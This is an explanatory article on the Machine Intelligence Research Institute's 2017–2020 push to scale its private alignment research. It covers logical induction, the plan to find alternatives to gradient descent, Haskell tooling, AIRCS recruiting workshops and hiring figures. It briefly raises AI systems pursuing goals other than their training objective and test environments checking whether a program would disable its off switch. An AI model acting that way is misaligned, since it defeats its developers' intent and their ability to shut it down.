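# MIRI's research expansion of 2017–2020 and its nondisclosed-by-default policy

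## What was MIRI working on before 2017?

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is an American nonprofit that works on the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence. In 2017, from its offices in Berkeley, California, it began a research programme that it expected software engineers to speed up, and it planned to hire about ten research staff over two years. In 2018 it announced that it would keep most of its results private. Its leaders said in December 2020 that the programme had largely failed, and by 2024 policy and communications had become the organisation's main work. MIRI had tried to use money and staff to speed up work on a problem that nobody yet knew how to state precisely. The progress of its earlier work explains why this seemed possible in 2017.

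Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and AI theorist, co-founded MIRI in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. According to Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that reviewed MIRI at length in 2016, its staff for some years mostly wrote for the public, courted intellectuals and co-hosted a conference, the Singularity Summit. In 2013 MIRI took its present name and turned to technical research. Nate Soares became executive director in 2015 and set its strategy throughout the later expansion. Malo Bourgon ran operations from 2016 and is now chief executive, according to Bourgon's *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* (2024).

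All three worked on the alignment problem, which is how to make an AI system pursue the goals its developers intend. In MIRI's 2018 research update, Soares illustrates the difficulty with evolution. Natural selection favoured whatever spread genes, but the humans it produced want things that merely correlated with spreading genes in the past. So people eat ice cream and use birth control. A developer who trains a powerful system on some objective could likewise end up with a system that pursues something else.

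### Agent foundations

Soares and the mathematician Benya Fallenstein wrote MIRI's first research agenda, called agent foundations, in 2014. Much of the theory of rational choice treats an agent as separate from the world and able to consider every state the world could be in. A real AI system would be part of the world it reasons about, and much smaller than that world. It might also have to predict its own behaviour, or that of a more intelligent successor. MIRI wanted to know what would count as good reasoning and good decisions for such a system.

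Soares describes the aim as clarifying ideas such as "alignment" and "AGI" (artificial general intelligence, AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities), so that whoever eventually builds AGI can see the problem. Nobody at MIRI expected the answers to work as blueprints. Yudkowsky compared the situation to that of a civilisation trying to land on the Moon before it has calculus or Newton's mechanics, when better rocket parts would not help much.

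This kind of work needs few people, or at least MIRI could find few who were able to do it. A researcher had to take a philosophical puzzle that no one had stated clearly and find a part that could be studied mathematically, with little evidence of which parts were worth studying. MIRI therefore required recruits to have very similar research taste to its existing researchers. Soares writes that before 2017, MIRI knew how to speed up its research only with a "(relatively atypical) breed of mathematician". He also suspected that the work was serial, since some confusions can't be resolved until others have been, and he thought the history of science showed that such advances tend to come from small groups. His example was Michael Faraday, who filled notebooks with intuitions about electromagnetism that James Clerk Maxwell later condensed into a few equations.

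### Logical induction

In MIRI's *2016 in review* (2017), Bourgon called a result from 2016 possibly the organisation's most significant technical result to date.

It starts from the problem that standard probability theory allows uncertainty about coin tosses but not about mathematics. Take the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. To someone who hasn't computed the digit, one in ten seems a sensible probability. But the theory requires that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. If the digit is a 7, the claim is a truth of arithmetic, and a truth of arithmetic follows from any statement, including "1 + 1 = 2". A perfectly rational reasoner must therefore be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2. An AI system with finite computing power, however, will be uncertain about many mathematical questions, including what its own programs will do.

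*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) solves part of this with an imaginary stock market in which every mathematical sentence is a stock. A share pays one dollar if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 30 cents amounts to a probability of 30%. A slow source of proofs, like a community of mathematicians filling a database, releases theorems day by day. The traders are computer programs that read the price history each day and place buy and sell orders. A trader's running time may grow only polynomially with the number of days, so it can't win by unlimited brute force.

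Suppose a market always prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents, and a trader buys one share a day. Once the statement is proved on some day *t*, the trader pays 50 cents each day for a share worth a dollar, so its profit grows without limit. The most it could ever have lost is the money it spent before day *t*. Garrabrant and colleagues say that a trader *exploits* the market if the possible values of its holdings have a lower bound but no upper bound. These values are taken over all days and, for each day, over every assignment of true and false that the theorems released so far allow. A logical inductor is a computable sequence of prices that no polynomial-time trader can exploit.

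Their main theorem is that a computer can calculate such prices, whatever the source of proofs. The argument goes by construction:

1. List all the polynomial-time traders. For trader number *k* and each whole number *b*, make a cautious version that can never lose more than *b* dollars, and shrink its orders by a factor of 2^(*k*+*b*). The shrunken orders add up to one "supertrader". If any trader on the list could exploit the market, the supertrader could too.
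2. Each day, before any trading, read the supertrader's plan and set prices at which the plan earns next to nothing.

Such prices always exist because traders may use only continuous strategies, in which no order jumps when a price crosses a threshold. A trader that buys at one price and sells at another must therefore do neither at some price in between. Without this condition, there could be no such price for a sentence like "my price today is below 50 cents". Below 50 cents the sentence is true and underpriced, and at 50 cents or above it is false and overpriced.

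If nobody can exploit the prices, each price must converge, because anyone could keep profiting from a price that swung forever between 40 and 60 cents by buying low and selling high. In the limit, every provable sentence is priced at a dollar, every refutable one at zero, and the rest according to the ordinary laws of probability. A stronger guarantee is that the market can learn to price theorems correctly before they are proved. If a program can quickly write out a list of theorems φ₁, φ₂, φ₃ and so on, then Pₙ(φₙ), the price of the *n*th theorem on day *n*, tends to one dollar, even if the proofs are long and turn up much later. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to G. H. Hardy, who would come to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas after checking enough of them. Similarly, if the late digits of π are hard to predict, the price of "the *n*th digit is a 7" tends to a sensible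 10 cents.

"Logical Induction" also lists 17 properties that philosophers, mathematicians and computer scientists had wanted from reasoning of this kind. The algorithm has 12 of them, though the researchers designed it to meet only two (that a computer can run it and that no trader can exploit it). That is decent evidence that they had found a natural definition and not one pieced together to satisfy the list.

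Garrabrant and colleagues write that logical inductors "are not intended for practical use" and concede that the algorithm has an "abysmal runtime". Its guarantees hold only in the long run, and "Logical Induction" proves that no computable rule can determine how long the run must be. A rule that could predict when the price of a provable sentence would come close to a dollar could also identify which sentences have proofs, and no program can do that in general. The algorithm also doesn't select which questions are worth its effort. Garrabrant and colleagues took as their model Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction from the 1960s. No computer can carry out that theory exactly, but its basic recipe (consult many experts, reward the accurate ones, penalise complexity) is now common in statistics and machine learning.

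### Deconfusion

Soares calls what MIRI gained from such a result *deconfusion*, which means becoming able to think about a subject "without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense". His example is infinity. At ten he wondered how 8 plus infinity could still be infinity, since subtracting infinity from both sides would give 8 = 0. The best mathematicians of 1700 were just as confused. At twenty he was not as good a mathematician as they had been, but he was no longer confused, because he had learned concepts that Georg Cantor and others had since worked out. A student can now learn in an afternoon that adding eight things to an infinite collection leaves it the same size, and that subtracting one infinity from another has no single answer.

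Logical induction was progress in this sense. A few years earlier, MIRI's researchers could not write down any theory of how, even in principle, to assign reasonable probabilities to mathematical statements, and now they could. Soares says his excitement did not come from any particular algorithm or theorem in the paper. Anna Salamon, a MIRI board member and the president of the Center for Applied Rationality, said that without this idea of progress she would have found MIRI's efforts "mostly inane".

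Open Philanthropy's reviewers reached a similar view in 2016, when they examined five results that MIRI had chosen as especially noteworthy. The review involved four technical advisers and eight outside academics, and one programme officer, Daniel Dewey, spent about 100 hours trying to understand the agenda. They found the work as a whole "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive", with one paper by Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar as a clear exception. They judged the total output to be about what one might expect from a bright graduate student working unsupervised for one to three years. Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 and decided against a grant of $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have paid for four to six more full-time researchers.

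The reviewers and Soares disagreed partly because they judged the work by different standards. The reviewers asked how hard the theorems were and how much they would reduce the danger from AI, while Soares asked whether a question had become possible to state. He later apologised that the papers he wrote for academic publication did "a pretty bad job" of explaining what he had been confused about beforehand. MIRI had also predicted that reviewers would probably be unimpressed without far more discussion than they had time for, whether or not it had made substantial progress. If so, a poor review is only weak evidence against MIRI. More troublingly, outsiders then have almost no way to tell whether a group is making progress or only feels that it is.

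Logical induction is a partial exception, because at least one person outside MIRI recognised it as progress after reading a long and careful paper. In 2016 MIRI had not yet written up the result and asked Open Philanthropy to keep it confidential, so no outside academic reviewed it. Once the paper was public, a machine-learning researcher gave it a "very positive review", which Open Philanthropy listed among its main reasons for renewing and increasing its support in 2017.

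### The machine-learning agenda

Open Philanthropy's advisers agreed that agent foundations was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years. As a hedge against a similar scenario, MIRI had already announced a second agenda in May 2016, *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, led by the research fellow Jessica Taylor. In its August 2016 strategy update, MIRI planned to give this agenda about half of its research effort. The agenda was based on the assumption that highly capable AI would be broadly similar to the machine learning of the day. It focused on limiting the harm when designers make mistakes ("error tolerance") and on getting the objective right ("value specification"). Patrick LaVictoire, Andrew Critch, Stuart Armstrong and Ryan Carey were to join Taylor, while Fallenstein, Scott Garrabrant and others continued to work on agent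 foundations. MIRI also hoped that a programme closer to mainstream AI would draw more machine-learning researchers into alignment.

The work started slowly. Soares had forecast "modest" progress in both error tolerance and value specification for 2016, but MIRI rated the year's progress "limited" in the first and "weak-to-modest" in the second. Bourgon attributed this partly to how preliminary the work was and partly to the months researchers had spent writing up results and proposals. Soares counted the time spent on those write-ups among the year's main mistakes. MIRI's *2017 Updates and Strategy* forecast "limited" progress in both areas for 2017, the lowest grade on the scale. By then Taylor was working with Garrabrant and Sam Eisenstat on a different problem, prediction methods that give rise to misaligned agents inside themselves. MIRI's *July 2017 Newsletter* (2017) reported that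 Taylor and LaVictoire had left.

MIRI's *2017 in review* (2018) reports that MIRI had cut back on the agenda after finding it "less obviously tractable" than its other work, and that the agenda's researchers had left on good terms for other projects. It is hard to say how much of the cutback was due to the problems themselves and how much to the departures, since a programme with a handful of people does not easily survive the loss of its leader. The timing is odd, because this was MIRI's only agenda built on the assumption that AGI would resemble existing machine learning, and in the same months MIRI's senior staff had come to think this more likely, since they now thought AGI might arrive sooner than they had supposed.

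### Staff and money

MIRI's research team was small in these years. At the start of 2015 it consisted of Yudkowsky, Fallenstein and Soares. Four people joined during the year and Soares moved into management, which made six. Growth in 2016 was slower than planned, and in March 2017 the team had seven research fellows and assistant fellows. MIRI had set a goal of ten in mid-2015, and Bourgon now expected to reach it within three or four months. MIRI spent $1.65 million in 2015 and about $1.75 million in 2016. Its income in 2016 was $2.29 million, 44% more than the year before, so at that point it was taking in more money than it had found researchers to spend it on.

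## What were the new research directions, and why would engineers speed them up?

In early 2017, MIRI's senior staff moderately shortened their estimates of how soon AGI might arrive. According to MIRI's strategy update that year, the research staff disagreed about the date, but on average they thought AGI before 2035 somewhat more likely than they had a year or two earlier. Together, they still assigned a medium-to-high probability to nobody having built AGI by then.

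MIRI listed several reasons. AI had become more exciting and better funded, which would probably draw more talented people into it. DeepMind, OpenAI and Facebook's laboratory FAIR had made AGI their stated goal, and more researchers were willing to think about it. Groups associated with AGI also looked more clearly profitable. The last reason was AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that had gone within months from being unable to beat the weakest professional Go players to dominating the best. MIRI was struck that this took no large conceptual advance. Fairly general methods with plenty of computing power had met surprisingly few obstacles, so MIRI lowered its estimate of how many breakthroughs AI still needed to rival humans in other fields. The other reasons concerned the effort going into AGI rather than how hard it is to build.

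In the same update, MIRI announced some "very preliminary and exploratory" research directions. Soares had handed much of his management work to Bourgon so he could spend more time on research, and MIRI began looking for software engineers who could quickly build and test safety ideas related to machine learning.

The ideas behind the new directions were older than the change of view about AGI, so that change better explains why MIRI hurried than why it chose these directions. In MIRI's 2018 research update, Nate Soares traced the directions to distinct ideas of Benya Fallenstein, Eliezer Yudkowsky and himself. Fallenstein had begun a predecessor of the work about three years before, and at least one direction drew heavily on approaches that Soares had considered in 2015.

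MIRI's most ambitious new direction was to replace machine learning's central technique, which seems at odds with the greater weight it now gave to futures in which AGI resembles existing machine learning. In its December fundraising appeal, MIRI (2017) gave a reason that partly reconciles the two. It expected that most kinds of AGI would be impossible to align after the fact without delays of several years, so the leading developers would have to choose designs that were easy to understand from the start. But the field would need time to change course, and it would have less if AGI came early.

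### Gradient descent and opacity

Most modern machine learning relies on gradient descent. A developer chooses a formula with adjustable numbers and defines a measure of how wrong its answers are. The training program calculates whether to raise or lower each number to reduce the error, adjusts them all slightly, and repeats the process.

Suppose the formula is *y* = *wx*, the right answer for *x* = 2 is *y* = 6, and *w* starts at 1. The formula gives 2, so the squared error is (2 − 6)² = 16. The slope of this error with respect to *w* is 2*x*(*wx* − *y*) = −16, so a larger *w* would reduce it. With a step size of 0.05, *w* rises by 0.8 to 1.8, and the error falls to 5.76. After more steps, *w* settles at 3.

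Anyone can see that this system has learned to multiply by three. But a large neural network has millions or billions of adjustable numbers, and the procedure doesn't select for values that a person could interpret. A developer can confirm that the network gives good answers without knowing how it reaches them. As Soares had illustrated with evolution, a system may end up pursuing something other than its training objective. If both goals lead to the same behaviour during training, a developer can't tell from good answers which one the system has.

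The comparison with evolution is weak in one respect, because developers, unlike evolution, can deliberately train a system on cases where the intended goal and its likely substitutes call for different behavior. Soares doubted that such improvements would be enough. He thought that even after major progress on making existing systems more robust, an AGI built on similar principles "would still be too opaque to align in practice".

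MIRI wanted developers to have what it called a "white-boxed" understanding of their system. They would know which problem each part was working on and how the parts interacted, and they could state and check every basic assumption behind their claim that the system was safe. MIRI compared this to secure software, whose builders can give a simple account of why it has no unforeseen vulnerabilities. Developers would also have to reject any change that made such an account impossible.

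MIRI had expressed this preference before. Its overview of its two earlier agendas, *Aligning advanced AI with human interests*, ranked an equation defining general intelligence above "an impressive but poorly-understood code kludge".

### The three published themes

Soares described the new work in November 2018 under three themes and withheld the technical details.

One theme was finding "entirely new low-level foundations for optimization" as an alternative to gradient descent. Soares wanted something as broadly applicable as gradient descent, and for some of the same reasons, but far easier to align. It did not have to match gradient descent in speed, computing requirements or ease of use. He expected most people outside MIRI to find it only academically interesting, and said that MIRI's algorithms would not "sort cat pictures from non-cat pictures anytime soon". He knew of many ways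 to attempt this that were "shallow, foolish, or otherwise doomed", but believed MIRI's had a chance.

Rob Bensinger shared the announcement on LessWrong, an online forum, in *On MIRI's new research directions* (2018), and two readers there raised difficulties with this theme. John Maxwell thought MIRI was confusing itself by using "optimization" in two senses. In machine learning the word usually means finding the maximum or minimum of a function, but MIRI also used it for an agent that changes its surroundings to suit its preferences. Maxwell doubted that the two had much in common. The contrast with gradient descent suggests that MIRI meant the mathematical sense. But Soares also hoped the work would help answer whether there is a loophole-free way to limit the amount of optimization going on inside an optimizer, which sounds more like a question about agents. Maxwell had found a real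 gap, but Soares already knew about it, since he admitted in the same update that he could not explain "optimization" without taking care to avoid nonsense.

Charlie Steiner worried that any program able to recognise cats would be complicated, whatever its foundations. Steiner suggested that one could perhaps build such a program from reusable parts, each small enough for a person to understand, with few connections between them. The program would still be complicated, but people could inspect it piece by piece.

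Steiner's suggestion resembles another of MIRI's themes, finding parts of cognition that can be "very transparent as cognition". Soares ruled out two easy ways to do this. The first was "good old-fashioned AI", in which programmers write explicit rules about symbols such as *cat* and *animal*. A person can follow every step of such a program, but nobody has written adequate rules for tasks like recognising a face. The second was to lose all contact with "subsymbolic" processing, the kind found in neural networks, where no single number need stand for a concept. MIRI was looking for something between explicit rules and subsymbolic processing, but Soares gave no example.

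The remaining theme was to experiment with alignment problems "deeper" than those researchers had previously put into computational environments. Such an environment is a small simulated world where a researcher can watch what a program does. Others had already built some to test, for instance, whether a program would learn to disable its own off switch. Soares did not name the deeper problems. When MIRI first announced its plan to run experiments, it warned donors that the word "experiment" means "most things tried don't work".

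Soares presented these as some of the themes, not as a list of projects. He did not publish how many projects there were, which of the three founders' ideas each drew on, or what the software did.

### Haskell and type theory

According to Soares, all the approaches used high-level abstractions to reason coherently about the systems MIRI built. In practice, the team wrote much of its code in the programming language Haskell and often thought about it in terms of type theory. Haskell is an unusual choice in AI, where most people use Python.

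A *type* is a kind of data, such as a whole number, a sentence, or a function that turns sentences into whole numbers. Before a Haskell program runs, a compiler checks that its pieces fit together, and it rejects a program that tries to divide a sentence by two. Types can also express more complex requirements. For example, they can require database queries to fit the structure of the tables they search, according to a university case study for REF, Britain's national assessment of research.

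Some languages also have *dependent* types, which can depend on particular values. A matrix's type can then include its number of rows and columns, so the compiler can reject code that multiplies a 2 × 3 matrix by a 4 × 2 matrix. MIRI (2019) told prospective applicants that experience with such type systems would be useful in its work.

Dependent types are expressive enough to state mathematical claims. Type theorists treat a statement as a type and a proof of the statement as a program of that type. A proof that A implies B is then a function *f* that turns any proof of A into a proof of B. A program that takes a proof *a* of A and the function *f*, and returns *f*(*a*), proves that if A is true and A implies B, then B is true. A type checker can confirm at once that the result is a proof of B, whereas a mistake in a proof on paper can go unnoticed until somebody else finds it.

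Soares told prospective recruits that they would know whether they had succeeded, since a question like "did my code type-check?" has a definite answer. This is a large part of why engineers seemed useful. A good programmer may not know whether a philosophical intuition about agents is promising, but can see immediately when code fails to compile and try again.

A type checker can confirm that a program meets a written definition, but not that the definition captures the intended idea. A researcher with a bad definition of "transparent" can write code that passes the check but isn't transparent in the sense they meant. Since MIRI's main difficulty was finding the right definitions, quick checks helped with only part of the job.

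According to MIRI's *2018 in review* (2019), the new directions required software systems and supporting infrastructure, and the work went "significantly slower than we'd like", partly because of the usual difficulties of developing software.

### Edward Kmett's public work

MIRI kept the programme's code private, but Edward Kmett, one of its best-known programmers, did much of his work publicly. He maintains many of the libraries that other Haskell programmers rely on. When MIRI (2018) announced in November 2018 that he had joined, it said he would divide his time between helping to recruit researchers and building a language for writing very complex programs with "known desirable properties". It added that his research was independent of the new directions and not part of MIRI's core focus. Kmett's code is therefore evidence of the tools MIRI thought worth supporting, but not of what the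 programme was building.

The language project predates the announcement. Kmett (2018) published code for a compiler, *coda*, two weeks earlier, under a copyright notice that begins in 2017. He later told Serokell's programming podcast, *Functional Futures*, that coda was part of his main direction at MIRI, which was to make functional programming (the style Haskell uses) work at a larger scale. Languages with dependent types, such as Agda and Coq, can guarantee a great deal about a program, but they stop the programmer at every step until all the types are right. Kmett found that this meant holding too much in his head. He wanted to write as freely as in Haskell and then refine the program until it was as trustworthy as one written in Agda or Coq. According to MIRI, Soares considered this goal very ambitious but said he would feel better about the world if there were efficient languages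 that also allowed strong formal guarantees.

Kmett also worked on guanxi, which Kmett calls "an exploration of relational programming in Haskell". An ordinary program turns inputs into outputs. A relational program states how several things are related, and the computer finds whichever are missing. Given the relation "*x* followed by *y* spells *cat*", the computer can list every way of splitting the word. *Call for Contributions* (Byrd, 2019) named guanxi among the languages of interest to a workshop, so the project existed by April 2019, a few months after MIRI announced Kmett's hiring. In a public programming session, *Haskell Live-Coding, Session 19, Relational Programming, Part 4*, Kmett changed a small guanxi solver to work more like a network of propagators, which are units that hold partial information and pass their deductions to one another.

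The evidence connecting this with the private research is thin. Propagators draw on order theory, the mathematics of relations such as "less than" and "part of", because the information in each unit can only become more specific. To convey what progress felt like in 2019, Soares gave the example of noticing that order theory was the right tool for three apparently unrelated problems. But he offered the example loosely, and order theory is used throughout computer science.

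Kmett described his role in a forum comment about 16 months into his time with MIRI. He worked "around the edges", looking for obstacles near MIRI's research that he could remove, partly because some of his projects needed outside feedback that he could not get by working in private. He occasionally helped "behind the curtain" when a private project came close to something he knew about, and he offered libraries for others to build on. MIRI credited him with ideas and contributions to its more engineering-oriented projects. It is reasonable to infer that the private code used the kind of techniques Kmett specialised in, but whether it used coda or guanxi is unknown.

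### The claim that the work would scale

Soares wrote that progress on the new directions was "more scalable in researcher hours" than MIRI's earlier work. He meant that excellent engineers from a variety of backgrounds could now contribute efficiently, whereas agent foundations had needed a rare kind of mathematician.

Part of the argument was that the labour could be divided. In 2017 MIRI said it was looking for engineers to implement experiments it already wanted to run, as well as researchers who could work very independently. The new directions called for software to test the researchers' intuitions and infrastructure to repeat those tests quickly. Several programmers can work on these at once. If their work helps researchers find the flaws in an idea sooner, the researchers can try more ideas.

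Soares also thought that the new work "seems to 'give out its own guideposts'" more than agent foundations did. When one result suggests the next question, a newcomer relies less on research taste. So MIRI "somewhat" relaxed its requirement that people match its taste very closely, though it still wanted people who were scientifically innovative and had a fairly similar outlook.

The claim changed how large MIRI thought it should be. It had previously planned to grow slowly to a budget of $3–4 million and then stay at 13–17 research staff. Now it described its ability to use more money productively as roughly "linear in research personnel additions", and it did not expect to run out of top-priority work for skilled people. This description of how much MIRI could usefully spend assumes that the tenth engineer would find work about as valuable as the first, but it does not imply that twice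 the staff would make twice the progress. A year later MIRI wrote that its new research areas could "absorb a large number of programmers and computer scientists".

Soares gave two main pieces of evidence that the research was going well, one of which was its history. When Fallenstein began the work that preceded it, nobody knew whether her intuitions would hold up. Since then they had kept leading to new lines of inquiry, and by 2018 nobody in the group expected the research to stall soon. Some hoped it would eventually lead to ways of attacking every basic problem in aligning an AGI that performs limited tasks.

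The other was that strands of research that had looked unrelated turned out to be connected. While working mainly on the new directions, Soares came across a solution to the original version of the *tiling agents* problem from agent foundations. The problem concerns an AI that will build a successor only if it can prove the successor's reasoning trustworthy. Results going back to Kurt Gödel show that a consistent proof system strong enough to do arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency, so such an AI can approve successors that reason in weaker systems than its own but has trouble approving one as capable as itself. Soares promised a paper on the solution "soon. Or, at least, eventually", and MIRI still listed it as forthcoming in May 2019.

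Both points support the claim that the ideas were fertile, but neither measures what an additional engineer contributed. Soares, one of the people who had started the programme, solved the tiling problem. MIRI was only just announcing its first engineering hires in December 2017, when it first described its use of money as linear in staff. The claim that engineers would speed up the research was therefore still a forecast, based on how the work felt to the people who knew it best. Soares acknowledged that it would be hard for anyone else to judge, writing that the understanding MIRI had gained rested for the moment on abstract arguments, with only weak support from concrete demonstrations.

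The forecast also depended on what was holding the research back. More engineers would help if it was the time needed to build and run experiments, but if it was a shortage of good ideas about what to build, they would have to wait for the same few people as before. At the end of 2019 MIRI reported slower progress than it had hoped. Soares was disappointed by how much of his time had gone into "deconfusing myself and shoring up my frameworks", work an engineer could not easily take over. MIRI was still optimistic that more staff hours would bring faster progress, and planned to add about ten more research staff by the end of 2021. A year later, MIRI (2020) reported that neither Soares nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in the programme to keep it as their main effort.

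## How did MIRI recruit, and how far did it get?

MIRI announced the new directions in April 2017, before it had engineers to work on them. In the same update, it invited programmers to intern on a trial basis, and its *May 2017 Newsletter* (2017) repeated the invitation. The interns spent the summer training as research engineers, and one of them got a job.

In December, MIRI (2017) introduced its first engineers. They included Jesse Liptrap, a mathematician who had spent four years on Google's Knowledge Graph, and Nick Tarleton, formerly lead architect at the search startup Quixey. MIRI also took on Sam Eisenstat, Abram Demski and Tsvi Benson-Tilsen that year, who all worked on agent foundations. But the researchers on the machine-learning agenda were leaving in the same months, so the team grew less than MIRI had budgeted for.

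MIRI now aimed to hire about ten research staff over the next two years, mostly software engineers. It did not expect this to be easy, but thought it would be easier than finding more researchers who could work independently. MIRI was willing to pay excellent applicants whatever salary they needed, and could afford to because 2017 was by far its best year yet for donations.

### Whom MIRI wanted

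MIRI (2018) told engineers that it was looking for "high-end Google programmer levels of capability" and that they didn't need "a halo of destiny". Nor did they need a PhD, a background in machine learning or any research experience, but they had to think naturally in mathematics or code and take seriously the aim of becoming less confused about alignment. MIRI also kept hiring for agent foundations, but more slowly, and mostly people it already knew through online forums, visits and summer programmes.

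In MIRI's *2018 Update*, Soares predicted that secrecy would make it harder to attract and evaluate researchers, because MIRI would have fewer chances to try out collaborations with them. He expected MIRI to face most of the drawbacks of secrecy in full, but said it would work hard to offset this one. It did so mainly by spending several days with candidates in person.

The fullest public account of the process comes from Arthur Milchior, in *AIRCS Workshop*. Milchior, a logician who had worked as a postdoctoral researcher, applied in 2019. Buck Shlegeris, the MIRI researcher who did much of its recruiting, had written on Facebook that every software engineer in the effective altruism movement who could imagine wanting to work at MIRI should apply. (Effective altruists try to work out how to do the most good with their time and money.)

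Milchior began with an online quiz from Triplebyte, a company that tests programmers for employers, and found it extremely easy. He then had two one-hour calls with a MIRI researcher. The first was about his background and his reasons for applying, and the other covered programming and theory and included a short exercise. Next, MIRI paid him to do a 14-hour programming task over two days. He earned more in two hours than a French PhD student earns in a day, though Shlegeris said the rate was lower than a contractor in the San Francisco area would charge. MIRI then flew Milchior to California for a workshop before making a decision.

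### The AIRCS workshops

The workshop was one of the AI Risk for Computer Scientists (AIRCS) workshops, which MIRI and the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) had run together since February 2018. According to MIRI, its hires and job trials typically came from these workshops. They lasted four and a half days and took place in a former bed-and-breakfast in Bodega Bay, two hours' drive from Berkeley. MIRI promises in *AI Risk for Computer Scientists* to cover all costs, including travel from anywhere in the world. It looked for participants in communities whose way of thinking seemed to suit the problem, such as functional programmers.

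Milchior describes 70-minute sessions in small groups, with long breaks for conversation. Much of the material was not about AI. CFAR's staff taught reasoning techniques such as "double crux", in which two people who disagree look for the claim their disagreement depends on. There were also three sessions of "circling", a group exercise in which people try to describe what they are feeling as they talk. One participant asked why they were doing this when they had only four days and had come to discuss AI. Milchior wondered how anyone could tell whether they had done the exercise correctly.

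Some talks dealt with AI directly. In one, Shlegeris compared the computing done by all the brains on Earth with the power of present and future computers. The comparison implied that a supercomputer should already be able to simulate a human being, and that a future one should be able to simulate the whole evolution of life. He asked the participants what was wrong with the argument. Milchior answered that a simulation would also need the brains' surroundings and their interactions with one another. He didn't voice his real objection, that complicated programs don't work until somebody has made a precise effort to get them working, so enough computing power alone would achieve nothing.

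He enjoyed much of the workshop, especially Edward Kmett's conversation about Haskell and programming language theory. After a session on double crux, he realised that he disagreed with the staff about AI largely because he was more pessimistic about the future of research in general. But he left without knowing what an engineer at MIRI would do all day, or why the staff thought the danger from AI was so great.

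He was most troubled that the workshop was also his job interview. The staff encouraged him to be open about his feelings while they were deciding whether to offer him an internship. They asked participants to practise the techniques on a personal problem, and one of his biggest was that he needed a salary. He had to fill in a feedback form before he knew the result. MIRI turned him down half a week later.

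Shlegeris replied that this was "indeed awkward" and that he wished he knew how to do it better. He confirmed that the decision had been based on the workshop. Beforehand, he had guessed that Milchior knew too little about AI safety to fit in immediately, but thought he was capable enough to be worth the risk. Anna Salamon of CFAR said that recruiting for MIRI was only part of the purpose, and that the organisers kept adjusting the format in response to feedback.

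Milchior himself pointed out that he was a disappointed applicant. Shlegeris, Salamon and another participant corrected several of his recollections, and he accepted some of the corrections. He also said that he had been glad to go and hoped people would read his account as positive overall. MIRI's *February 2020 Newsletter* (2020) linked to his account, so MIRI did not try to hide the criticism.

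The favourable accounts come mostly from people connected to MIRI. Kmett, a MIRI employee, had attended eight to ten workshops, partly to learn how to discuss AI risk with programmers. MIRI wrote that participants reported "really enjoying" the events. Another commenter on Milchior's post thought that most people at such gatherings had a strongly positive experience and managed to ignore the effect on their job prospects. That may well be right, but nobody in the discussion offered survey results. Many attendees had also not come to get a job, so how much they enjoyed the events doesn't affect Milchior's complaint about the interview.

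### Interns, summer fellows and retraining grants

MIRI often wanted to work with people before offering them permanent jobs. In 2018 it hosted nine research interns for an average of about two and a half months each, at a total cost of about $170,000, or roughly $7,500 per intern per month. MIRI said it had raised intern pay because engineers had other good offers. It wanted to hire three of the nine and had made formal offers to two of them by the time it reviewed the year.

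MIRI also worked with CFAR to run a summer fellows programme for mathematicians, which lasted two and a half weeks. In 2018 more than 170 people applied for 30 places, up from 50 for 20 places the year before. Interest therefore grew fastest in the programme that suited agent foundations, where MIRI was hiring slowly.

MIRI also gave retraining grants from $150,000 that Open Philanthropy had set aside for them. The grants let technically skilled people take three to six months off to prepare for a career in alignment. Two people received a total of $54,000 in 2018. Shlegeris said in a public question-and-answer session, *I’m Buck Shlegeris, I do research and outreach at MIRI, AMA*, that by late 2019 the programme paid people to study machine learning for three months.

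### What the workshops yielded

MIRI ran eight AIRCS workshops in 2018. One participant joined MIRI full-time and four became interns. That November, MIRI counted about ten participants with good prospects of joining within a year, including two who had recently interned. The full-time hire was evidently Ben Weinstein-Raun, a former engineer at the self-driving car company Cruise, whom MIRI had met at a workshop.

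In a reply to a comment on Milchior's post, Salamon said that recent workshops had about 15 participants each. If that was also true in 2018, about 120 people attended that year, and fewer than one in a hundred had joined MIRI's staff by the end of it. That count is a little unfair because internships and trials delayed job offers, but the ratio was also low over a longer period. MIRI held another eight workshops in 2019 and added eight research staff over the two years. Even if all eight came through AIRCS, MIRI held at least two workshops for each person it hired.

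Little is known about where the others went. MIRI reported that "several" participants from 2018 had since joined other organisations working on AI safety, but did not name them. One recipient of a retraining grant, Carroll Wainwright, became a research scientist at the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit. MIRI counted such outcomes as successes, because it also wanted more people to work on alignment elsewhere. But it had told donors that it was growing to speed up its own private research, and these outcomes did not help with that.

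### From 11 researchers to 20

MIRI's posts are inconsistent about who joined in 2018. In the summer, MIRI announced two full-time research hires, Shlegeris and Weinstein-Raun. In November, it wrote that it was "up two research staff" towards its goal of ten. Its review of the year lists three additions (Weinstein-Raun, James Payor and Kmett) but omits Shlegeris.

The most likely explanation is that MIRI counted Shlegeris as a 2017 hire and announced him late. Shlegeris said he started recruiting for MIRI in late 2017, before it set the goal or very soon after. The two people in the November count would then be Weinstein-Raun and Payor. Kmett, whose hiring MIRI announced that same week, would be the third. But "up" could also mean additions minus departures, in which case the posts can't be matched name by name.

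MIRI added three people in the first year, which left seven to hire in the second. In its review of 2018, it lowered its forecast to between six and eight hires by the end of 2019, though it still thought nine or ten possible. In December 2019, MIRI reported that it had grown by eight research staff and that a ninth, Seraphina Nix, would join in February. She would bring the team to 20, including one person on a six-month trial, which implies that MIRI had started with about 11.

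The new staff included Jeremy Schlatter, a software engineer who had worked at Google and OpenAI, and Rafe Kennedy, who had studied physics and philosophy and worked at a data science startup. MIRI came close to its target for research staff, but not all the new people were there to build the private software for the new directions. Evan Hubinger, a former intern, planned to continue his work on amplification, an approach to alignment that Paul Christiano of OpenAI had proposed, and Kmett had his own language project.

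In November 2018 Shlegeris wrote that MIRI would hire dozens of engineers if it could and would probably manage about ten in the next year. A year later someone asked him why MIRI had announced only two. He answered that the real number was around five, so he had been "off by a factor of two".

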